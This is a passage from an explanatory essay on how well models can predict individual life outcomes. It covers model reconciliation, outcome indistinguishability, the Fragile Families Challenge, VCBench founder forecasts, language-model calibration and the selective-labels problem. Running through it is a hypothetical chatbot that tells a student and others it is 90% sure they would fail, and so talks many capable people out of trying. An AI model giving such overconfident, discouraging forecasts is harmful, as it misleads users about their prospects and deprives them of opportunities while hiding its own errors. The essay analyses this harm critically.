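3. In each of these two groups, compare each model's average forecast with the share who succeeded.
4. Pick the worst of the four errors, measured as the squared error times the group's share of the population. Correct that model by shifting all its forecasts for that group by the amount of the error.
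5. Repeat until the models differ on less than the permitted share of people.

In the example, the marks model is 30 points too high for Mara's group, and the hours model is 30 points too high for applicants with lower marks and short hours. These errors tie for the worst, so the procedure can start with either. If it starts with Mara's group, it lowers the marks model's figure for that group from 70% to 40%, then lowers the hours model's figure for the other disputed group from 70% to 40%. Two more rounds raise the remaining 20% forecasts in the disputed groups to 40%, after which the models agree about all 400 people, and both give Mara a figure of 40%.

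Ignoring rounding, each correction improves the corrected model's Brier score, lowering it by the group's share times the squared error. The first correction lowers it by 0.125 × 0.3², or about 0.011. Since the score can't fall below zero, the corrections have to stop, and Roth and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many there can be. In the example, both models' scores fall to 0.169.

The procedure guarantees that the models improve and come to agree about almost everyone, but not that they are right. In the example, both still give a 70% chance to applicants with top marks and short hours, 80% of whom got a place. The procedure never corrects this because the models never disagreed about those people.

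The procedure also needs outcomes for the specific people the models disagree about. Of the 50 applicants like Mara, 20 succeeded, which would be unlikely if the true rate were either 70% or 20%. If the hours model's forecasts had discouraged all 50 from applying, the university would have had no outcomes to compare the forecasts with, however many results it had for everyone else. The outcomes must also be new, because a model can match its training data without being right about anyone else.

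Guaranteeing agreement in advance takes much more data than spotting one large error. Roth and colleagues derive a formula in which the number of outcomes needed grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), where ε is the smallest difference that matters and α sets the share of people for whom it may remain. With both at 10%, this comes to 100,000 outcomes before constants and logarithmic factors. They call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. A national admissions service might have that many outcomes, but Mara's department, with 200 students a year, would need 500 years to collect them.

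Roth and colleagues also discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They admit they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest that, because few people are in his position, an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours the person. That is reasonable for an institution that decides about thousands of people, but it is less help to a student who has only two chatbots to consult.

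They also propose letting outsiders challenge a model. A challenger names a group, and the model changes if the group is large enough and its average forecast is far enough from the results. Mara could challenge the marks model on behalf of applicants who work long hours, but not on the grounds that she is an exception, because one applicant is too small a group. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* likewise says that predicting for many people at once helps to reduce the problem across the population, but that statistics alone can't solve it for one individual.

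### Forecasts that pass for the real thing

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) propose testing a model, without a rival to compare it with, by whether an auditor can tell its predicted outcomes from real ones. The auditor receives records of people with either their real outcomes or invented ones. Each invented outcome is drawn at random using the model's probability, so an applicant with a forecast of 70% has a 70% chance of being recorded as getting a place. The model passes if every test in an agreed collection gives a positive result almost equally often on real and invented records.

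One such test might measure the share of applicants who have top marks, long hours and a place. In the example, they make up 5% of the real records (20 out of 400) and, with the original marks model, an average of 8.75% of the invented ones (35 out of 400). If the permitted difference is 1 percentage point, the model fails. This test finds the same error as the hours model, but the auditor had to think of the test, whereas Roth and colleagues' procedure gets its groups from the disagreement.

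After the procedure, both models pass that test. They fail a test for the combination of top marks, short hours and a place, which appears in 30% of the real records and about 26% of the invented ones. So agreement between two models is a weaker standard than passing a good collection of tests. But passing still wouldn't show what anyone's true chance is, because the same records could come from a world in which every outcome was fixed in advance but there was no practical way to predict it.

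Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the standard, depending on what the auditor can see. At the first level, the auditor sees only people and outcomes. At the second, the auditor also sees the model's forecast for each person. This level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated both overall and within each of many overlapping groups. At the third level, the auditor can get the model's forecast for any person, including people who aren't in the records, and at the fourth, the auditor can read the model's code. The third and fourth levels are harder to satisfy, and Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to get forecasts for cases they choose, instead of seeing only the model's past forecasts.

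### Why a confident tone is not evidence

None of these methods relies on how confident the forecaster sounds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned not to rely on confidence while helping to assess candidates for officer training during his national service in the Israeli army. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011), he describes one test, which the army had adopted from the British. Eight candidates who didn't know one another, with their rank badges removed, had to solve a problem together on an obstacle field while the assessors watched for leaders.

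The assessors felt certain about what they had seen. Every few months they compared their forecasts with the opinions of commanders at the officer school, and each time, Kahneman writes, the forecasts were "largely useless". The commanders' opinions were only a proxy for leadership and covered only candidates who had reached the school, which may have made the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. But the assessors accepted that their predictions were little better than guesses, and still made the next ones with the same confidence. This reminded Kahneman of an optical illusion that persists even when people know about it, so he called it the illusion of validity.

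In his view, people feel confident when the story in their heads is coherent, even if the evidence behind it is thin. Mara's chatbot can also turn her marks, her shop job and her missing number theorist into a coherent, persuasive story about why she would fail, and it could probably write an equally persuasive one about why she would succeed. A fluent explanation may make her more inclined to believe the 90% figure without making it more accurate.

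The army kept both the forecasts and the commanders' opinions, so the assessors could find out how unreliable their certainty was. To check the 90% the chatbot gave her, someone would need a record of the other students it gave 90% and how many of them failed.

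## How well models predict people whose outcomes were recorded

Nobody has kept such a record for Mara's chatbot, but researchers have built a few for other people and other outcomes. These records show how accurate forecasts can be when there is plenty of data, an agreed definition of success and results to check against. A chatbot that has read a few paragraphs about a student, and is predicting something vaguer and further off, shouldn't be more confident than the accuracy of those forecasts justifies.

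### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test is a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). It used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. The 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school marks, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest.

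The organisers scored the forecasts by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of giving everyone the average)

A score of 0 means the forecasts are no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone, and 1 means they are perfect. The best entries reached about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school marks. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were between about 0.03 and 0.06.

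For comparison, the organisers fitted a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries predicted only slightly better. Although the teams used very different methods, their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

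An R² also limits how bold a forecaster can afford to be. For a yes-or-no outcome, the squared error is the Brier score. If the forecasts are calibrated and the base rate is b, their average Brier score is b(1 − b) minus the variance of the forecasts. Giving everyone the base rate scores b(1 − b), so

R² = (variance of the forecasts) / b(1 − b)

Suppose half of all people succeed at something and the best achievable R² is 0.05. The best forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.25), or about 11 percentage points, so a typical forecast lies between 39% and 61%. Someone who regularly forecasts 90% for such an outcome either knows far more than the 160 teams did or is overconfident.

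Mara's case is different because the base rate in her year group is only 3%. With an R² of 0.05, the standard deviation of the predictions is 3.8 points, so the 10% chance of success the chatbot gave her is almost two standard deviations above the average. The chatbot therefore needs to justify putting her chance so high. The invented chatbot that gave 40 students a 10% chance and the rest 1.25% has an R² of 0.04, about the same as the best teams achieved for eviction.

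### Why the error remained

Four years later, Lundberg and colleagues went back to find out what the models had missed. For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), they interviewed 40 of the families at length, choosing them with the help of the earlier forecasts. They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting a model's expected squared error into two parts:

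expected error = (variation among people with identical data) + (squared gap between the model's forecast and the true average for such people)

A model's prediction error consists of irreducible error, which no method can remove without new information about each person, and learning error, which more training cases or a better method can reduce.

The 400 applicants for doctoral places illustrate the split between irreducible error and learning error. A model that used only marks had a Brier score of 0.185, and because it was calibrated, no model could have done better with marks alone. If someone also records working hours, a model that predicts the true success rate in each of the four groups scores 0.163. A model that is given both marks and hours but uses only the marks still scores 0.185, of which 0.163 is irreducible error and 0.022 is learning error.

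Irreducible error depends on what people have measured. Lundberg and colleagues trace it to events after data collection ends, things the surveys never asked about, and imprecise answers. Better surveys would help with the last two, but no survey could record a death in the family two years after the final interview. Learning error also remained, because a few thousand families are too few to reveal complicated patterns among thousands of variables. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that we should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

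*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) presents life2vec, a model trained on a much larger dataset, Danish national registers covering about six million people. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job, a change of income or a diagnosis, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Life2vec did better than the other methods the team tried and was right about 78% of the time.

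The 78% figure comes from a test in which half the people had died, a far higher share than in the general population. Suppose 1% of people in this age range die within four years, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Among 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 78 of the 100 who die and wrongly flag 2,178 of the 9,900 who survive. Only about 3.5% of the people it flagged would die. An insurer could still use these predictions to price thousands of policies, but a flagged person would learn only that their risk of death is higher than average but still low.

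### Language models and start-up founders

The closest thing to a scored judgement of prospects by language models comes from venture capital. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models the career histories of 9,000 anonymised founders, most of them American, and asked which would succeed. Each history stops before the founder started the company in question.

A founder counts as successful if the company was worth more than $500 million when it was sold or went public, or if it raised more than $500 million. By that standard, 810 founders in the data, or 9%, succeeded. The failures are founders whose companies initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million and then had no sale, public offering or substantial further funding within eight years. A founder who sold her company for $80 million fits neither definition, so she isn't in the data. Leaving out such founders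 probably makes the task easier, because the models never have to distinguish an outstanding founder from a fairly good one. Every founder in the data had already persuaded someone to invest, so the results give no direct evidence about people whom investors turned away.

Chen and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged founders who succeeded, and recall, the share of successful founders whom the model flagged. GPT-4o had a precision of 29.1% and a recall of 16.2%. GPT-5 flagged far fewer founders, with a precision of 53.7% and a recall of 4.3%.

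These precision figures depend heavily on the 9% success rate. In the market as a whole, Chen and colleagues put the rate at 1.9%. To see what precision would be there, we need the hit rate h, which is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate f, the share of unsuccessful founders whom the model wrongly flags. With a base rate of b,

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

GPT-4o flagged about 131 of the 810 successful founders. Its precision was 29.1%, so it must have flagged about 320 of the 8,190 unsuccessful founders, a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. Among 10,000 founders in the market, 190 would succeed. At the same rates, GPT-4o would flag 31 of them and 383 founders who fail, for a precision of about 7%.

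| Model | Precision at 9% | Recall | Founders flagged out of 9,000 | Estimated precision at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | about 65 | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | about 280 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | about 450 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | about 4,440 | 2.7% |

The correction assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when the mix of founders changes. *Rule Forest* (Griffin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) partly checks this assumption by testing models on 8,204 founders at the real 1.9% rate. GPT-4o-mini reached a precision of 7.9%, close to the 7.6% estimated here. o3 reached 7.7%, well below the 12.6% that the same correction gives for it, but in this test it was given a few worked examples and flagged a much larger share of founders than in VCBench.

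Chen and colleagues compare the models with investors. Of the founders whom leading venture capital firms back at the earliest stage, 5.6% reach the $500 million mark, which is 2.9 times the market rate. GPT-4o's 29.1% is 3.2 times the rate in the test set, and Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o outperforms the firms. The corrected 7.4% is also above 5.6%, and at 3.9 times the market rate it makes the lead look larger. But the comparison is loose. Investors can choose only among founders who approach them and accept their money, while the models could pick anyone. The investors' misses presumably include companies that sold for $80 million, which the models never had to judge. A leading firm's money and contacts may also help a company succeed, so the 5.6% may not reflect forecasting skill alone. Chen and colleagues warn about the difference in deal flow and about applying the multiples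 to the real market.

A model could also do well by recognising the founders. When Chen and colleagues hid only the founder's name, GPT-4o's precision was 45.8%, compared with 29.1% after full anonymisation. They suspect that recognition explains most of the difference, although full anonymisation also removed useful detail. Similarly, a chatbot's judgements of well-known careers may be accurate only because its training data included how those careers turned out.

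### Results from 2026

Newer models have replaced all nine, and specialised systems have overtaken them on this benchmark. The leaderboard ranks systems by F0.5, which combines precision P and recall R but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

GPT-4o scored 25.1%, the highest of the nine. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a system from Vela Research led with 36.6%. Vela, where several of the benchmark's creators work, trained the system by rewarding correct predictions.

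Ihlamur's results suggest that these scores depend little on sophisticated reasoning. A single rule, predicting success for anyone who had already sold a company or taken one public, scored 28.9% on 900 founders. His full model, which uses 28 features of a founder's career, scored 28.1% on the 4,500 founders whose results the organisers keep private. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026), a preprint, reports that an ordinary random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, scored 24.6% on the public half of the data, close to GPT-4o.

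The rule works only for founders who have succeeded before, and 84% of the successful founders in Ihlamur's validation sample had not. He found almost nothing in the career data to distinguish them from the founders who failed. On the private half, his full model identified only 73 of the 405 successful founders. Ihlamur attributes the limit to the data rather than the method. The leader's higher score casts doubt on the exact ceiling he claims, but the pattern is plausible. If past success is the strongest signal, a second-year student like Mara has had little chance to show it.

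*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) sets a similar task for product launches instead of founders. It covers 67,292 launches featured on Product Hunt, a site where users vote on new products. Of these, 528 (0.78%) led to a Series A investment round within 18 months. This outcome is easy to date, but it depends on investors' decisions, much as the interviews and offers that Eightfold is said to predict depend on employers' decisions.

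Three Gemini models received 11 facts about each launch, such as votes and rank, but not the product's name, and were told the base rate. Ihlamur and colleagues used average precision to measure how well each model ranked the launches. This is calculated by going down the ranked list, noting at each success what share of the launches so far were successes, and averaging those shares. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.044 after training on other launches from the same years. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.034, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though more capable in general, scored only 0.023. On F0.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the regression scored almost the same, 0.129 and 0.127. The sample had only 53 successes, so any of these differences could be due to chance, and the Gemini models might have done better with the product descriptions.

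The best trained system in PHBench had an average precision of 0.126 on the sample that the researchers used to choose it from 144 candidates, but 0.037 on launches that played no part in the choice. On those launches, it had an AUC of 0.81, but only 5 of its 50 top-ranked launches led to a Series A round. When successes are this rare, a model can rank most pairs correctly and still be wrong about most of the people or companies it recommends.

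A recorded outcome may not be final. Last year's graduates, for example, have not had time to become professors. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) tested a language model on a British fund's past investments and found that the year of investment alone predicted write-offs with an AUC of 0.72, because none of the 73 most recent investments had had time to fail. It therefore restricted the test to 142 investments at least three years old, where the model reached an AUC of 0.68, or 0.71 with extra checks on its scores. These figures may still be too high, because the system searched today's web for evidence and successful companies leave more of it.

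### Whether the percentages can be trusted

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) measured the discrimination and calibration of four language models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, with subjects including income, health and flight delays. The models received a description of each case but no examples with answers. The strongest model was GPT-4o and all four are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

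GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 across the datasets' main tasks, so it usually ranked cases much better than chance. Its calibration was poor, with a median gap of 24 percentage points between forecasts and results. If a 90% forecast were too high by that much, only about two-thirds of such cases would turn out as predicted. On some tasks, nearly all of a model's forecasts were too high, and on others nearly all were too low. Anyone with enough recorded outcomes could correct such an error, but without them there is no way to know whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Extreme forecasts tended to be more accurate than moderate ones, mainly on tasks where the model already performed well.

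Success on one question was also a weak guide to success on another. Ren and colleagues had the models predict different columns of the same dataset. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUC, and differences between questions about the same kind of people accounted for the other 81%. Part of this is because some questions are harder for any method. When Ren and colleagues compared each AUC with that of a model trained on the answers, the share between datasets rose to 53%. But someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast cares how accurate it is, whatever the reason. A chatbot's success at predicting students' exam marks is therefore only modest evidence that it can predict their careers.

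### Training on events that resolve

One way to improve the percentages that models give is to train them on how events turned out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues did this with news in *Future-as-Label* (2026). For each training case, they collected articles published up to a certain date and generated a yes-or-no question about something that would be settled later. Qwen3-32B reasoned about the articles and gave a probability. A separate model, which had access to later articles but not to the forecast, determined what had happened. Qwen3-32B's reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result.

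This reward is a proper scoring rule, and it penalizes confident mistakes severely. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance gets −0.11 if it happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. At 60%, the rewards are −0.51 and −0.92. The model made four attempts at each question, and training strengthened the reasoning behind attempts that scored above the average of the four.

After training on 5,120 questions, the model answered 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Training lowered its average Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better) and its calibration error from 22 points to 10. Before training, the model did barely better than answering "50%" to every question, which scores 0.25. But the weak starting point doesn't fully explain the gain, because the trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size.

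This kind of training is hard to apply to Mara's question. The events resolved within days or weeks, and Turtel and colleagues discarded any question they couldn't settle with high confidence, because the reward is computed from the result. The model is therefore never trained on questions that nobody will ever be able to answer. Its developers could train it on whether students get doctoral places, which takes months to find out, but it would then learn to predict who gets a place, which is different from who is able to do research. Caution learned on elections and company news may carry over to careers, but nobody can assume it will, given how poorly success carried over between questions in the tests by Ren and colleagues.

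### Simple formulas against experts

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that institutions generally should not use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight consequential systems, including ones for hiring and for identifying students likely to drop out, and found the same set of problems in each.

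Limited accuracy is only one of these problems. Developers predict a proxy instead of what matters, and the people in the training data may differ from those the model is used on. People can change their behaviour to raise their scores. Even an accurate prediction may not point to the right decision, because a university can know that a student is likely to drop out without knowing what would help her. If people get a serious chance to contest their scores, the system loses much of the efficiency that justified it. Wang and colleagues therefore think developers should have to show that such a system does no harm.

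The standard defence of predictive models is that someone has to decide anyway, and human judges are often worse. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this case in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), after reviewing about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes. The experts almost never did better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reports a similar result from 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people they were assessing.

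*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) compared how well formulas and experts predict job performance. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with later performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' overall judgements. This is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-4o and investors, because the formulas and the experts combined information about the same candidates.

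One reason for the difference is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while an expert may weigh them differently at different times. The exact weights matter little. Griffin and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions about founders, such as whether the founder had held a senior post at a start-up. Counting the yes answers scored an F0.5 of 0.097, and a model that learned a separate weight for each question scored 0.098. Experts may still know which questions to ask, even if they are poor at combining the answers. When Griffin and colleagues replaced eight of the questions with ones from an experienced investor, precision rose from 10% to 16%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

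Meehl also described the best case for overriding a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Overriding it is right here because the broken leg is decisive and too rare for the formula to include. But experts find such exceptions too often, and the studies suggest that their overrides reduce accuracy more than they improve it.

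These findings answer the objection about accuracy better than they answer the other objections. A formula that predicts a proxy better than the admissions committee does still predicts only the proxy. But a department with 20 doctoral places and 100 applicants has to reject 80 of them somehow, and replacing a better ranking with a worse one helps nobody. It could use a lottery, but that would discard whatever predictive information the formula provides.

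Mara's situation is different because nobody has to rank her. She can take the hard seminar next term instead of relying on the chatbot or a professor's hunch, and her results would give her evidence about her ability that neither of them has.

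## Missing outcomes of people who were turned away or gave up

If Mara believes the chatbot and switches to economics instead of taking the hard seminar, she gets no evidence about her ability, and nobody can check the chatbot's forecast. The founders in VCBench had all raised money, and the employees in the hiring studies had all been hired. A mistaken forecast of failure does the most damage to people who never get that far, and the records needed to detect the mistake don't include them.

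Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" for such records in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail. The court learns whether he would come back for his hearing only if she releases him, because a jailed defendant can't skip it. Researchers can therefore score a model only on defendants whom judges released, and judges don't release people at random.

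Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors give the definitive examination only to patients they suspect of being ill, a new test can look better or worse than it is.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never come into existence. An unexamined patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later examination could still find it. But a jailed defendant isn't free to miss court, so there is no outcome to discover. Mara's case is like the defendant's, because if she leaves mathematics, there will be no research career to look up.

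### Refused or discouraged

When a university rejects applicants, it keeps their application forms, their marks and perhaps the reasons. It also knows how many people it rejected and can compare them with the people it admitted. A researcher could find out how some of the rejected applicants did elsewhere.

Filtering advice, which leads some people not to try, may leave no such trace. Mara's department knows that she chose economics, as several students do every year, but has no record that a chatbot put her off mathematics. The company that runs the chatbot may have the conversation but doesn't know what she did next, so no record shows that her outcome is missing.

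*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes situations in which a model's own scores determine which of its forecasts anyone can check. For example, a lender publishes a model, scores each applicant and sees the outcome only if the score reaches a cutoff. A discouraging chatbot has a similar effect, except that each user has a private cutoff. One student might give up when the chatbot says it is 60% sure they would fail, while another carries on at 95%, and nobody records either decision.

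### A perfect record among 100 people

Suppose a chatbot tells each of 1,000 people that it is 90% sure they would fail if they tried. Of these, 900 give up. The other 100 try anyway, and 90 of them fail, so anyone who checks the chatbot's record will find it perfectly calibrated.

But the chatbot made its forecast about all 1,000 people. If everyone had tried, between 10 and 910 would have succeeded, depending on how many of the 900 who didn't try would have done so. The record is therefore consistent with any success rate from 1% to 91%.

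Suppose 40% of the 900 would have succeeded. Adding those 360 people to the 10 who did succeed gives 370 out of 1,000, or 37%. The chatbot's record would still be perfect, because it covers only the 100 people who tried. But the chatbot should have been 63% sure of failure, not 90%, and it talked 360 people out of something they would have managed.

The economist Charles Manski developed the general theory of such worst-case bounds from around 1990. The calculation splits the success rate into a known part and an unknown part:

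success rate if everyone tried = (share who tried × their success rate) + (share who gave up × their unknown success rate)

The unknown rate among those who gave up can be anything from 0 to 1, so the distance between the two bounds equals the share who gave up, here 90 percentage points. More data of the same kind don't narrow that range. If everyone tries, someone who doubts a 90% forecast can test it with about 86 results. But if 900,000 of a million users give up, the range still runs from 1% to 91%.

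Calculating this range requires knowing how many people gave up, so a department that sees only the 100 who tried can't do it. If 9,900 people had given up instead of 900, the range would be 0.1% to 99.1%.

Training the chatbot on its own record would not correct its estimate, because its developers would see 10 successes among 100 people and conclude that 10% was right. They could also fill in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers for people whom a decision-maker rejected. But if that model had learned from the same 100 people, it would predict about 90 successes among the other 900, and the overall rate would again be about 10%. That rate would appear to be based on the outcomes of 1,000 people, although only 100 had been observed.

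### Assumptions that narrow the range

Anyone who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the 900.

| Assumption about the 900 who gave up | Their success rate | Rate if all 1,000 had tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 1% to 91% |
| Just like those who tried | 10% | 10% |
| No more likely to succeed than those who tried | 0% to 10% | 1% to 10% |
| At most twice as likely to succeed | 0% to 20% | 1% to 19% |
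| At least as likely to succeed | 10% to 100% | 10% to 91% |

Getting a single figure requires assuming that people whose outcomes are missing are like those whose outcomes were observed. Researchers usually make a weaker form of this assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", that people with the same recorded facts have the same chances whether or not anyone saw their outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this assumption to get exact estimates. It also requires overlap, meaning that outcomes are observed for some people with each combination of recorded facts. But a decision-maker often knows things that aren't in the data. Mara knows whether she enjoys being stuck on a problem for a week, and this could affect both whether she gives up and whether she would succeed.

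People with real promise may know it and ignore the chatbot, which would make "no more likely to succeed" a reasonable assumption about those who give up. But people may also ignore it because they are overconfident, or because their parents can pay for a wasted year. Those who give up may be the ones who take evidence seriously, which is a good sign in a mathematician. I don't see how the record of the 100 could settle this.

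The range can be much narrower when the question is whether a model would do better than the people who decide now. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this question as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company could check the model against repayment records in cases where the model was stricter than the loan officers, but it had no records for cases where the model was more lenient, because those loans had never been made.

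Suppose that loan officers refused 600 of 1,000 applicants, including 50 whom the model would have accepted. Only those 50 make the difference between the two error rates uncertain, because the model would also have refused the other 550 and so made the same mistakes on them. If all 50 would have defaulted, the model made 50 mistakes that the officers avoided, and if all would have repaid, the reverse is true. The difference is therefore known to within a range 10 percentage points wide.

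This works because the company ran the model on old applications without acting on its scores, so it could check the model's refusals against the results for people the officers had lent to. A chatbot's discouragement takes effect as soon as the user reads it, and the more users give up because of it, the fewer results there are to check it against.

### How often people act on a chatbot's advice

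The 900 people who gave up are invented, but a large trial gives some idea of how readily people follow such advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

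Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. In a breakdown by topic, which apparently covers slightly different participants, the figures were 64.8% for careers, 70.5% for relationships and 73.0% for health. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice.

These are the participants' own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The control group had only talked about hobbies, yet 59.5% of them reported following the advice, which suggests that the advice was often easy to follow. The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, and didn't test what people do after a forecast of failure. So 64.8% is not an estimate of how many students would drop mathematics if a chatbot told them to, but it is a reason to doubt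 that nearly everyone would ignore the chatbot.

If 65% of the 1,000 people gave up and a tenth of the other 350 succeeded, the success rate if everyone had tried could be anywhere from 3.5% to 68.5%. That range is still far too wide to test a 90% forecast.

People's willingness to follow advice doesn't show that the advice is good. Compared with talking about hobbies, talking about a personal problem slightly lowered well-being right after the conversation, and the groups no longer differed at the follow-up. Participants who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people in the control group who had followed advice about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

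### Borrowing outcomes from the most lenient judge

Some decision-makers accept people whom others would refuse, and their records contain outcomes that would otherwise be missing. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in a method called contraction. Suppose a university allocates 200 doctoral applicants at random to two professors, 100 each. Professor Lin admits 60, of whom 18 drop out. Professor Weber admits 40, of whom 10 drop out. To find out whether a model would choose better than Weber:

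1. Take the applicants admitted by the more lenient professor, Lin. All 60 have known outcomes.
2. Rank them by the model's forecast.
3. Remove the 20 with the worst forecasts, which leaves 40, as many as Weber admitted.
4. Count the dropouts among those 40. Suppose there are 6.
5. Compare the 6 with Weber's 10.

The model's choices produce fewer dropouts at the same admission rate. Nobody had to guess how a rejected applicant would have done, and it doesn't matter if the professors noticed things in interviews that aren't in the data. But applicants must have been allocated at random, because otherwise Lin may have had better ones. The comparison also tests Lin's first selection together with the model's, since the model might have admitted some of the 40 people Lin rejected, and contraction provides no evidence about them.

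In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to bail in New York City. They first looked at the 1% of defendants whom their algorithm rated riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of them, and of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were rearrested. If the judges could tell which of these defendants were safer, they presumably released those, so the ones they jailed would have done even worse if released.

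The researchers then compared strict judges with lenient ones. Strict judges jailed extra people from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing 48.2% as many people. The comparison shows that judges could do better at preventing crime and missed hearings, but a judge might also consider whether a defendant will lose his job or who will look after his children.

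Records from two groups of decision-makers can also reveal more than records from the most lenient group alone. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that combines them. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to cautious or generous officers, and a model would lend to 50% of all applicants. The cautious officers' records show that at least 28% of all applicants are people the model would accept who would repay, and at least 2% are people it would accept who would default. The generous officers' records put these minimums at 25% and 12%. Because assignment was random, both sets of minimums apply to all applicants. So people the model would accept who would default make up at least 12% of all applicants and at most 22%, which is 50% minus 28%. The generous officers' records alone would give a range of 12% to 25%.

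For a chatbot, the people who ignore its advice are the closest equivalent to defendants released by a lenient judge. But they weren't chosen at random, so they may differ from those who gave up in ways that affect their chances. Mara's department could run a better test with human tutors. If it assigns students to tutors at random, and one tutor encourages almost everybody to go on, the department could rank that tutor's students by the chatbot's forecasts, without showing them the forecasts, and see who succeeds. With a handful of students a year and a base rate of 3%, this would take a very long time. Using an earlier outcome, such as getting a doctoral place, would make the test more practical. Developers could also create the missing variation by randomising who gets which advice.

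### Expert agreement in place of an outcome

Even the most lenient decision-maker always rejects some kinds of applicant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard methods for correcting unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even if the data contain everything the experts knew. These methods typically give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones, but no such people exist if every expert rejects applicants of that kind.

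One proposal is that when experts consistently make the same decision about similar cases, a developer can use that decision in place of the missing outcome. When they disagree, the outcome stays missing. Suppose mathematicians read the files of the 900 who gave up and agree that 500 of them had no chance. If the mathematicians are right, at most 400 of the 900 would have succeeded, and the range of possible success rates for all 1,000 shrinks from 1%–91% to 1%–41%.

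The method depends on experts being right when they agree. In 1900, a panel of professors might have agreed that a woman had no future in research mathematics, and the method would have treated their prejudice as data. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest using their approach to check whether a model trained on such data is likely to be unreliable and to discriminate.

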